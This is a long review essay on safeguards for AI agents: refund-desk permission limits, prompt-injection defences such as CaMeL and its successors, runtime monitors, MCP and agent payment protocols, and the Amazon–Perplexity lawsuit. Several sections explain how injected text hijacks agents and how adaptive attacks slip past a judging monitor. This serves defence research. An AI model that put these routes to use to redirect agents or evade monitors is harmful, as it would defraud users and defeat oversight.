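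The two sides are closer than they appear. Gao accepts that agents may act through APIs if the results appear on a screen people can inspect. Lù and colleagues suggest translating between the two interfaces so that the page people see reflects what the agent has done. Wang and colleagues concede that many systems will have to serve both people and agents. A shared record of the work seems more important than making people and agents use the same interface.

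Researchers disagree about how much an agent's interface should allow. Bechard and colleagues recommend that anything a person can do on the screen should also be possible through the API, because agents that write code readily find and combine the functions a platform offers that way. Lù and colleagues suggest that an agentic interface might let an agent do more than today's web APIs allow, but less than a person can do. A company that follows Bechard and colleagues' recommendation will probably get more work out of its agent, but it also gives the agent more ways to cause harm.

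### Success rates and safety

Most of these experiments count a task as successful if the requested result exists at the end. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks did not rule out other changes. They separately reviewed every request that altered data and found that unintended changes were rare with both the browser and the terminal. That is encouraging, but most of the tasks were simple, and the study did not test what happens when someone tries to mislead the agent.

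Failures also differ in how much harm they do. The agent that couldn't order the iPad failed its task, but it didn't buy the wrong thing. In a hypothetical case, an agent with a general API completes 800 of 1,000 refunds, gives up on 190 and pays the wrong customer 10 times. With a narrow refund tool, it completes 400, passes 599 to staff and pays the wrong customer once. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would score the agent twice as high with the general API, even though it makes ten times as many wrong payments.

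Measuring efficiency can mislead in the same way. Gao found that extra confirmation steps made tasks longer, but did not measure how much they improved safety. These steps help in the rare case when the agent is about to make a serious mistake, so a test with few such cases will make them look like wasted effort.

An interface also offers little protection if the agent can bypass it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with ordinary commands on a software task, and only 6 of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. A certificate for those tools would have covered only part of what the agents did in the other 15. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that agents use structured calls when the calls' meaning and authorisation are adequate and use the screen otherwise, with the same policy checks and records for both. A $500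 limit on the refund agent's API protects the company only if the agent can't issue a larger refund on the billing page.

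## What can a permissioned interface guarantee, whatever the agent does?

Suppose the company closes the billing page to its refund agent, so that every refund the agent issues has to go through one permissioned API. The company can then guarantee some things whatever the agent does. If the API rejects any refund above $500, the agent can't issue a larger one, even if it is confused or following an attacker's instructions.

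*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) separates two properties of such safeguards. Confinement means that nothing the agent does takes effect in the outside world until a monitor releases it. This holds even for a hostile agent, if the monitor works and the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. Authorisation means that the monitor releases only the right actions. Hempel and colleagues don't guarantee authorisation, because it depends on what people wanted, which they can rarely write down in full beforehand. The researchers can only measure how often the monitor decides correctly.

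### Seven mechanisms

The table shows what the common mechanisms do for a refund desk if the agent can't bypass them.

| Mechanism | Makes impossible | Makes cheaper to repair | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Actions the job never needs, such as changing the company's bank details | Investigations, because the agent could reach fewer systems | Misuse of the remaining permissions |
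| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Using a copied token later or on another ticket | Leaks, which end by themselves | Anything done with a valid token |
| Typed actions with preconditions | Refunding a charge that doesn't exist | Errors the agent can correct after a refusal | Wrong refunds that meet every condition |
| Spending and rate limits | Losses above the limit | Mass errors, which reach fewer customers | Harmful refunds below the limit |
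| Idempotency | Paying twice because the same request arrived twice | Lost connections, because the agent can ask again | Two separate requests for one refund |
| Staged commitment with undo | Payment before the waiting period ends | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Logs | Nothing | Most mistakes, because staff can trace them | The harm itself |

Least privilege means giving each caller only the permissions its job requires. For example, the refund agent can read charges and issue refunds but can't trigger payouts.

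A token is a string of characters that a program sends to prove what it may do. Anyone who copies a long-lived token can keep using it, so a safer system issues tokens that each cover one ticket and expire after, say, 15 minutes. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, applies the same idea to approvals in software and hardware engineering. Each approval covers one exact action for a limited time, and software checks it again just before the action takes effect. At the refund desk, these limits would prevent a manager's approval of a $900 refund for one customer from being used for another customer, or for the same customer a month later.

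Preconditions are facts that the API checks in its own records before it acts, such as whether a charge belongs to the customer who opened the ticket. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested such checks on airline customer-service tasks. In many of the agent's failures, the tools had accepted changes that broke the airline's policy and returned no error. With a check before each change, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, completed 42.0% of the tasks, up from 29.6%. A refusal gave the agent a chance to correct itself. However, the method works only for rules that software can decide from its records.

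A spending limit enforced by the platform blocks larger payments even when the agent tries to make them. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an operator asked for a $1,200 refund that needed approval. In one setup whose refund tool had no limit, the refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. A team of specialised agents handled the request correctly in 57 of 60, but nothing in the tool would have stopped them from paying. Once the platform enforced a $500 limit, no larger refund went through. The limit still allowed a $500 partial refund that the customer had never agreed to accept.

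Idempotency means that repeating a request has no further effect, as when a server recognises a repeated refund request by its unique number. Koch points out that a timeout can leave an outcome unknown, so the agent can't tell whether the customer has the money. The company should derive the request number from the charge, because an agent that makes up a new number for each attempt could still pay twice. As a further precaution, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) first runs its program on simulated data, because a program that gets stuck halfway through a live run can repeat payments when it restarts.

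Staged commitment delays an action's final effects so that it stays easy to cancel. Hempel and colleagues' monitor applies an agent's file changes to a private copy and holds its outgoing messages, giving the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue. If the agent's next steps look harmful, the monitor discards the changes and messages. It can't hold a request if the agent needs the real reply to continue. A refund desk could hold each refund for a day before sending it to the bank. This is the closest the desk can get to a pilot's option of abandoning a landing and going around, but it makes the customer wait.

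A log is complete only if every action passes through the component that records it, and it is trustworthy only if the agent can't edit it. Koch warns that even such a log can show what happened without proving that the outcome was acceptable, so someone still has to read it and judge the outcome.

### The largest possible loss in a day

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company issues 200 refunds a day averaging $40, or $8,000 in total. Its API could still allow the agent to refund 50,000 past charges worth $3 million, each in full and only once. At one request per second, this would take about 14 hours.

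| Limits on refunds | Largest possible loss in a day | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000,000 | The agent refunds every charge |
| $500 each | $2,800,000 | Only $200,000 of the charges are above $500 |
| $500 each, 300 a day | $150,000 | 300 × $500 |
| $500 each, 300 a day, $12,000 a day in total | $12,000 | The daily total |

The $500 limit alone lowers the daily maximum by only 7%. The $12,000 daily limit matters much more, but it has to cover the whole account. If the company runs ten copies of the agent and gives each its own $12,000 limit, the maximum is $120,000 a day. The loss also grows until somebody notices, so $12,000 could become $36,000 over a long weekend without checks.

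These limits cover only refunds, so cancellations need their own limit. If the agent can also cancel subscriptions, it could cancel 1,000 of them at $480 a year and put $480,000 of annual revenue at risk without using any of the refund budget.

Limits also delay legitimate work when something unusual happens. Suppose a billing fault charges 2,000 customers $40 twice, so the company owes them $80,000. Ordinary refunds use $8,000 of the $12,000 daily limit, which leaves $4,000. The agent would need 20 days to pay everyone back unless somebody raised the limit, and it is easy to forget to lower it again.

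### A harmful refund that every rule allows

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a ticket in which a customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. Suppose that the charge was $180, that company policy leaves such refunds to staff, and that nobody agreed to anything. The agent believes the claim and requests the refund. The API then makes these checks:

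- The token is valid and covers this ticket.
- The charge exists, belongs to this customer and is recent enough to refund.
- Nobody has refunded it before.
- The amount is below $500, and the day's total is below $12,000.
- The money will go back to the card that paid.

The request passes every check, and the company loses $180 that it didn't owe.

The company could require a manager's approval in its own records before the API pays. This would stop the $180 refund, because software can check a record more easily than a customer's claim. It would also send more cases to managers. Even experienced staff sometimes believe a customer who falsely says the software never worked, and if the manager does, the API will pay. The limits guarantee that all such mistakes together cost at most $12,000 a day.

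Permissions also can't make the agent pay what the company owes. An agent that rejected every ticket would break none of these rules.

### Prompt injection and CaMeL

In prompt injection, text in an agent's inputs makes it follow someone else's instructions. This works because a language model reads its user's request and everything else, including emails and web pages, as a single stream. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream while safely handling instructions in another. In late 2026, Hempel and colleagues still described models as unreliable at this.

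In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed dividing the work between two models in assistants that read private data and take actions. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. An injection can't add a step to the privileged model's plan, but it can still change data that the plan uses, such as an address.

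Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues closed much of that gap with CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
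2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. It has to return an email address and can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, CaMeL can ask the user.

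The tags, called capabilities, record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. A malicious email can change the address but not the plan, and the check in step 5 can catch the changed address.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker tasks in four simulated environments, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Hempel and colleagues reran the test and confirmed the security, but they found a large loss of useful work with two of three models.

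| Model | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks without a defence | Ordinary tasks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reported a similar result, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and 29 of 97 ordinary tasks were completed. Both papers present rival systems. Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL with nobody available to approve actions it blocked, so it looks less useful than it might with a person present.

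*The LLMbda Calculus* helps explain the loss by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of ordinary tasks with one model and 71% with another, and 5 of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the ordinary tasks with either model. In about two-thirds of the pairings of a user task with an attack, the attack needed a step that the user's plan would never contain, so CaMeL's separation of its two internal models was generally enough to stop it. The policies therefore prevented a lot of useful work in order to stop a few more attacks. They may help more against attackers who adapt to CaMeL than against a fixed benchmark.

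### Improvements to CaMeL

The agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* recovers much of the lost work by letting the planning model choose to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, before the model has seen any untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded.

This exception is safest when the data can take only a few values. If the quarantined model must sort each refund ticket into one of eight categories, a malicious ticket can cause the wrong choice but can't supply an account number. The attacker controls at most three bits of information, since log₂ 8 = 3.

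Both successful attacks involved the same user request, which was to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had changed the file. The paper finds that three other systems, including CaMeL, had similar remaining failures. A system that tracks where data came from can block all payments based on such files or allow them, but it can't determine whether a particular instruction is genuine.

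CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that one agent can correctly treat text as untrusted, then pass it to another that reads it as an instruction from its user. The system as a whole then breaks the rules even though each agent follows its own. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. On an extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the new channels. The channels lowered the rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so the demonstrated flaw is a better reason to adopt them than the benchmark score.

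CaMeL also uses more tokens than an ordinary agent. Its developers reported about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens, according to Hempel and colleagues. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it for agents that operate a screen, and that version used 1.88 times the tokens. A related design that called the planner again at every step added 29.6 times the tokens.

### Rules for sequences of actions

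An agent can follow every rule about single actions and still do something the company didn't intend. Suppose a customer complains about an $80 order. The agent refunds the $80, sends a free replacement worth $80 and adds a $50 goodwill credit. Each action is within its own limit, but the customer receives $210 for an $80 order. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that limits the total for each order, and the monitor has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

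According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences supplied with agents check one call or one prompt at a time. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several newer systems whose checks extend beyond a single call or prompt, including VIGIL, which checks the order of actions and how values pass between them.

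*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before CaMeL runs it. The plan is a program, which the system turns into a diagram of every path it could take. A model checker then searches those paths for rule violations. In a security team's example, no plan may disconnect a computer without approval. If the checker finds a path that does, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing every open ticket, which CaMeL's own policies can't naturally express. But the method treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans.

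*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes a new policy for each task. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week, a simple list of allowed tools has to include the payment tool, and the agent could then pay anyone any amount. Sapien's policy makes the agent read the transactions first, then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount found there. A separate model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, so in most cases it never sees text an attacker could have changed. If the user asks the agent to do a subtask described in a web page or document, Sapien writes that part of the policy after the agent has read the page or document.

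Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then asking whether any sequence of allowed actions would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for lists of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the attacks mostly misused tools that the task required. Sapien ruled out 65% of the 212 attacks on this benchmark, and the lists ruled out 32%. Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it, but the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

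More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on meaning. For example, an agent might email false information to the right person, and no exact rule can decide whether a summary is faithful. Sapien can use another model to check, but a malicious document might mislead that model too. Sapien also can't control the agent's final message to its user, because the agent writes it without using a tool.

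### Writing the rules correctly

Even a simple rule can contain a mistake. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a check looked for recipients under a fixed list of field names, but the benchmark's email tool used different ones. Testing may not reveal such gaps. In the same study, when the agent's instructions included a set of warnings, no attacks succeeded on one benchmark, but 1.9% succeeded on AgentDojo. An attack success rate of zero can mean that the software makes an attack impossible, or only that the model refused every attack in the test.

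Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and concluded that writing the rules is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of the translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8% of GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning, and 34.2% of those from the best specially trained model. An incorrect rule with valid syntax is dangerous because the checker may find no violations in an unsafe plan. These models are old, and Tiffany and colleagues had better results with newer ones on a different task. Still, badly written policies accounted for 16% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on Toolathlon.

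The survey found that checks made while an agent runs were the most mature approach, but they covered only single steps or short sequences. No approach gave reliable guarantees and complete coverage while also handling large tasks, capturing meaning and preserving useful work. The survey gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

One of those claims, from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), is that blocking unsafe actions often leaves agents unable to finish their tasks safely. The paper tested two small models on airline and retail customer service. Its checks intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

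This is weak evidence against permissioned interfaces, because the checker was the same model with different instructions, and after three rejected attempts the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. An API with a $500 limit would reject every request above that amount. But the study shows that a refusal helps only if the agent can find an acceptable alternative, and these agents rarely could. The newer agents in Tiffany and colleagues' Toolathlon test recovered within one retry after 84% of refusals.

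### Strict rules and useful work

Some designs make agents less useful from the start. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction is acceptable for a refund desk, where tasks are predictable, but a general assistant would lose much of its value.

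The tools also affect how tightly a company can write its rules. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a payment tool with a recipient and an amount is easy to constrain, while a tool that runs any program is not. The general-purpose access that helped Bechard and colleagues' agents complete more tasks is therefore the hardest kind to control. A company that knows which tasks the agent will have to do may get better results by building the missing narrow tools.

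People can also approve exceptions, and CaMeL relies on this. Its developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who see too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything.

Hempel and colleagues measured how much work a strict rule can block. When their monitor refused every action that its policy couldn't clearly approve, the agent completed 42.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. When a language model judged the doubtful actions instead, the agent completed 85.1%, about the same as without a defence, and only 2.7% of attacks succeeded. Any safety advantage of the strict version was within the normal variation between runs. In a separate test, an attacker who adapted to the monitor succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks occurred when the user had told the agent to follow a document and the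 judging model treated the document's instructions as the user's.

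## What infrastructure for agents is being built, and who controls it?

The refund company owns its API, so it can set limits and block ways around them. But an agent that shops for a person has to use systems owned by others. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes for at most $120. The shop and the agent have never dealt with each other, so both depend on shared protocols.

Chan and colleagues sort the infrastructure for such dealings by three functions:

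- Attribution links actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or somebody else responsible for it.
- Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with others, for example through a separate channel for agents' traffic.
- Response infrastructure detects harmful actions and remedies them, for example through incident reports and ways to undo what an agent did.

Most of what companies have built so far is for interaction. Attribution is at an earlier stage, and there is very little shared infrastructure for response.

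### Who sent the agent?

An agent is not a legal entity, so a shop with a complaint has to find the person or company behind it. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions, and they compare the link to a car's licence plate. Without it, one person could run thousands of agents that pose as separate customers. The link could also help prove that an agent really made a contract on its user's behalf.

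Ordinary web traffic does little to identify agents. Each request includes a short text that names the browser, but any program can send any text. In a lawsuit discussed below, Amazon alleges that Perplexity's shopping agent sent the same text as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. The shop looks up the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows whose key signed the request, but not which user the agent serves or whether that user wanted the purchase.

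Delegation standards deal with part of that gap. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. An IETF extension lets one token name both the user and the program acting for them. An IETF group called WIMSE works on identities for programs that call each other across systems. But with a token that allows "purchases", a program meant to buy shoes could also buy a television, unless the issuer set a narrower limit.

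*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST blog series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents. These posts aren't standards, though they can influence later ones.

Identifying agents reduces their users' privacy. If an agent shows the same ID to a shoe shop, a pharmacy and a dating site, the three can combine their records of its user. Chan and colleagues point out that the identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for purposes such as legal action, or the agent could reveal only that some real person is responsible for it. An intermediary that held these identities would be an attractive target for thieves. Showing a different ID to each shop would stop shops from combining records, but it would also make it harder for a shop that had caught a fraudulent agent to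 warn the next one.

People who want to avoid identification may still be able to. Chan and colleagues note that identity information attached to content as metadata can be removed, and that watermarks may be removable too. Ordinary users could therefore lose privacy without determined fraudsters being identified.

### The Model Context Protocol

Once the shop has accepted the agent, it can offer its services through MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The shop runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "search products" or "place order". The agent's software includes a client that calls them. Under the version of 28 July 2026, a purchase goes roughly like this:

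1. The client can ask for the list of tools and receives each one's name, description and inputs.
2. It sends a request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The request also carries the protocol version, the client's name and the features the client supports.
3. If the tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail, such as a shoe size, the server replies that it requires input. The client sends the request again with the answer attached.
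4. The server returns the result.

In earlier versions of MCP, a connection began with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session number. The client then had to repeat that number in every later request, and a request failed if the server that received it didn't recognise the session. Now each request carries everything the protocol needs, so any of the provider's servers can handle it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows the difference in sample requests.

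To keep a basket between requests, the shop gives the agent a basket number to send back. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog recommends this over hidden sessions because the model can read the number and pass it from one tool to another. But the shop has to check that the basket belongs to the caller, since somebody else might learn the number. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the whole revision as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

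The request's header, which software reads first, now also includes the tool's name. A gateway, which screens traffic before it reaches the server, can therefore allow searches and block orders without reading the rest of the request. But the standard headers don't include the price, so a gateway that reads only those can't distinguish a $112 order from an $11,200 one or enforce a spending limit.

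Much of the new version concerns logins. A client may deal with many servers, each with its own login service, and a malicious server could trick the client into handing over a login code issued by a legitimate service. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients must now check which service issued a code whenever the response names the issuer, and they must not reuse one service's credentials at another.

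These attacks are possible partly because MCP connects parties that have no prior relationship. Developers traditionally register an application with a service by hand before it can log in, which establishes some trust. In an account by the Agentic AI Foundation, Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, explained that MCP has to connect clients and servers that have no prior information about each other. The July version moves toward having each client publish a description of itself at a web address. The server can then tell who controls the address, but not whether they are honest.

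Servers can also describe how risky their tools are. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches outside systems. If the server leaves the hints out, the tool is assumed to be risky on all four counts. Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a dishonest shop could label its ordering tool "read-only", and an agent that skips confirmation for such tools would place an order without asking.

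MCP is in wide use. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that downloads had quadrupled during the year. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of agents. Agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries at Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, and this is a better sign of real use. By the end of 2025 there were more than 10,000 published MCP servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

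### Who runs MCP?

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. The other top-level members at the start were Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Bloomberg, Cloudflare and Google, according to InfoQ (2025).

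Below that level, "gold" membership costs $200,000 and "silver" costs $10,000, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new paying members in February, including American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Huawei, bringing the total to 146.

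No company can now change MCP alone, and a group of maintainers decides what goes into the specification. But most of the foundation's money comes from companies that sell agents or the services agents use. The foundation protects these companies from each other better than it protects a person using an agent to buy shoes, who has no obvious representative there.

### Other agents and ordinary websites

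The shop may have its own agent, which the user's agent might ask for delivery by Friday. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for such exchanges in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task and receive progress updates and a result, without either agent revealing its internal workings.

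An agent's owner writes its card, and the protocol doesn't test whether the agent has the skills listed there. The shop also controls what its agent sends, so a reply about delivery could contain a prompt injection. *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), a guide that the consultancy IntuitionLabs has since updated, reports that A2A has reached version 1.0. It also warns that the foundation's membership and activity show industry interest but don't establish that agents can work together reliably or safely.

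NLWeb, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, tries to make ordinary websites easier for agents to use. It lets a site answer questions asked in everyday language. An agent can ask for running shoes in size 42 under $120 and get back a structured list of products. Each NLWeb site also works as an MCP server. The format makes prices and sizes easier to read, but the shop could still list a false price.

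WebMCP works inside the browser. A website's developers register the page's functions as tools, so an agent can call "add to basket" instead of finding the button. The user stays logged in and can watch the same page. Engineers from Microsoft and Google have drafted it in a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Such groups can publish proposals that the consortium has not approved as standards. As with other tool lists, the benefit depends on which tools the developers provide.

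### Paying for the shoes

Card payment systems are normally designed for purchases that a person makes directly. If an agent makes the purchase, the bank may not know whether the customer agreed to it. A payment mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the user authorised. Google proposed three kinds of mandate in its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with more than 60 other organisations taking part.

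A cart mandate covers a purchase that the user approves on the spot. The shop signs an offer for exact goods at an exact price, and the user signs it too. An intent mandate covers a purchase made while the user is away, under conditions set beforehand, such as running shoes in size 42 for at most $120 by Friday. A payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

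If the shop, the agent and the bank supported all these layers, the purchase might go like this.

| Step | What passes between the parties | What the recipient can verify | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent contacts the shop | A signed web request | Whose key signed it | The user never asked for shoes |
| The agent searches | An MCP request, then a list of shoes | That the messages have the right format | The descriptions are false or contain a prompt injection |
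| The shop makes an offer | A signed cart: one pair, size 42, $112 with delivery | That the shop made this offer | The agent chose unsuitable shoes |
| The user approves | The same cart with the user's signature | That the user's key signed this cart | The user didn't read it |
| The bank pays | A payment mandate | That the signatures match and an agent took part | The shoes never arrive |

The purchase is riskier if the user is away. A dishonest seller could hide text in a product description that persuades the agent to buy a worthless pair of shoes for $119. The price would still be below the limit, the size right and every signature valid. The mandate limits the loss and helps show afterwards who authorised what, but it doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well.

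### Sending the shoes back

If the wrong shoes arrive, the user needs the third of Chan and colleagues' functions, which the new protocols do little to provide. MCP's hints can mark a tool as destructive, but none of the four hints describes how to reverse the tool's actions. To get the money back, the user would mostly rely on the shop's returns policy and the card company's usual dispute process.

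Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs and common languages are useful only if others recognise them, while ways to oversee an agent or undo its actions help even the first company that adopts them. That may explain why companies have built their own oversight tools, such as Stripe's approval rules for refunds, and worked together on protocols for connecting agents. A purchase that involves a shop, a bank and a courier is harder to undo because no single company controls all of it.

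### Do any of these schemes certify anything?

None of them certifies that an agent or its environment is safe. A signature authenticates a company, a token or mandate authorises an action, and an agent's card contains its owner's description of the agent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) comes closest to certifying environments, with its tests of software development kits. According to its blog, the official Ruby kit passed all the conformance tests and qualified for the top tier. The tests cover only the protocol, so a shop could still use the kit to build a server that charges every customer twice.

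Organisations with strict security rules need more. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes controls that limit each program's access, restrict the flow of data between levels of sensitivity, and record access decisions. A hospital can't implement these controls if its agent connects to MCP servers without a register that identifies each server and the data it may receive. The hospital can build the register itself, but another hospital would have no particular reason to trust it.

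A certifier would also have to keep up with changes to the protocol. The July version was the fifth in less than two years, and it dropped features that existing servers relied on. MCP's maintainers have now promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

### A separate economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose designing an entire market for agents, which they call a sandbox economy, instead of connecting agents to existing markets one protocol at a time. They describe sandbox economies by whether people design them or they emerge on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily money and the effects of trading pass between them and the human economy.

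They expect that, without intervention, agents will create a vast and highly permeable economy that nobody designed. Agents could then coordinate on a scale that people can't. But a failure among them could spread to everybody else, and people with better agents could gain at the expense of people with worse ones.

The paper suggests giving each user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency and letting the agents bid for scarce resources in auctions. Users would then start with equal bargaining power, regardless of what they own outside the market. The paper also discusses "mission economies", which are markets that reward agents for work toward a shared goal, and the identity and oversight systems that any such market would need.

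The idea resembles the refund desk's daily limit on a larger scale. Suppose 10,000 agents trade with each other in credits, and the operator caps the exchange of credits for dollars at $50,000 a day in total. If a fault makes the agents bid prices up to absurd levels, at most $50,000 leaves the market that day, however many credits change hands. The limit works only if the agents have no other way to get real money and nobody outside has promised to honour the credits.

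A tight boundary also makes the market less useful. The shoes have to come from a real factory and the seller wants real dollars, so every legitimate purchase crosses the boundary. The operator has to choose between a low limit that blocks trade and a high one that allows losses. The proposal is probably easiest to apply to resources that stay inside one organisation, such as computing time or meeting rooms, because the operator can see and reverse every trade. Deciding who should run a public version, and who could overrule its operator, would be much harder.

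### May a shop refuse an agent?

All of this assumes that the shop wants the agent's business, and Amazon often doesn't. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf.

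Amazon says that a company that buys from other businesses on behalf of its customers should do so openly and respect each business's decision on whether to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' tickets. A shop also has practical reasons to care, since an agent may store customers' passwords or buy the wrong thing, and the shop may have to deal with the complaint.

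Perplexity replies that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, customers who may log in and buy shoes may use a tool to do it. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon has a lot to protect, since its shopping assistant, Rufus, reached more than 300 million users in 2025 and generated nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales, according to PPC Land.

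A district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect. The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August.

The decision depended on how the assistant communicates. It takes a screenshot on the user's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser then requests pages from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and that here the user accesses Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's tool. Amazon's claim under California's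 hacking law failed for the same reason. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

Civil liberties groups had supported this outcome. The EFF, which campaigns for digital rights, called it the right conclusion legally and technically. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

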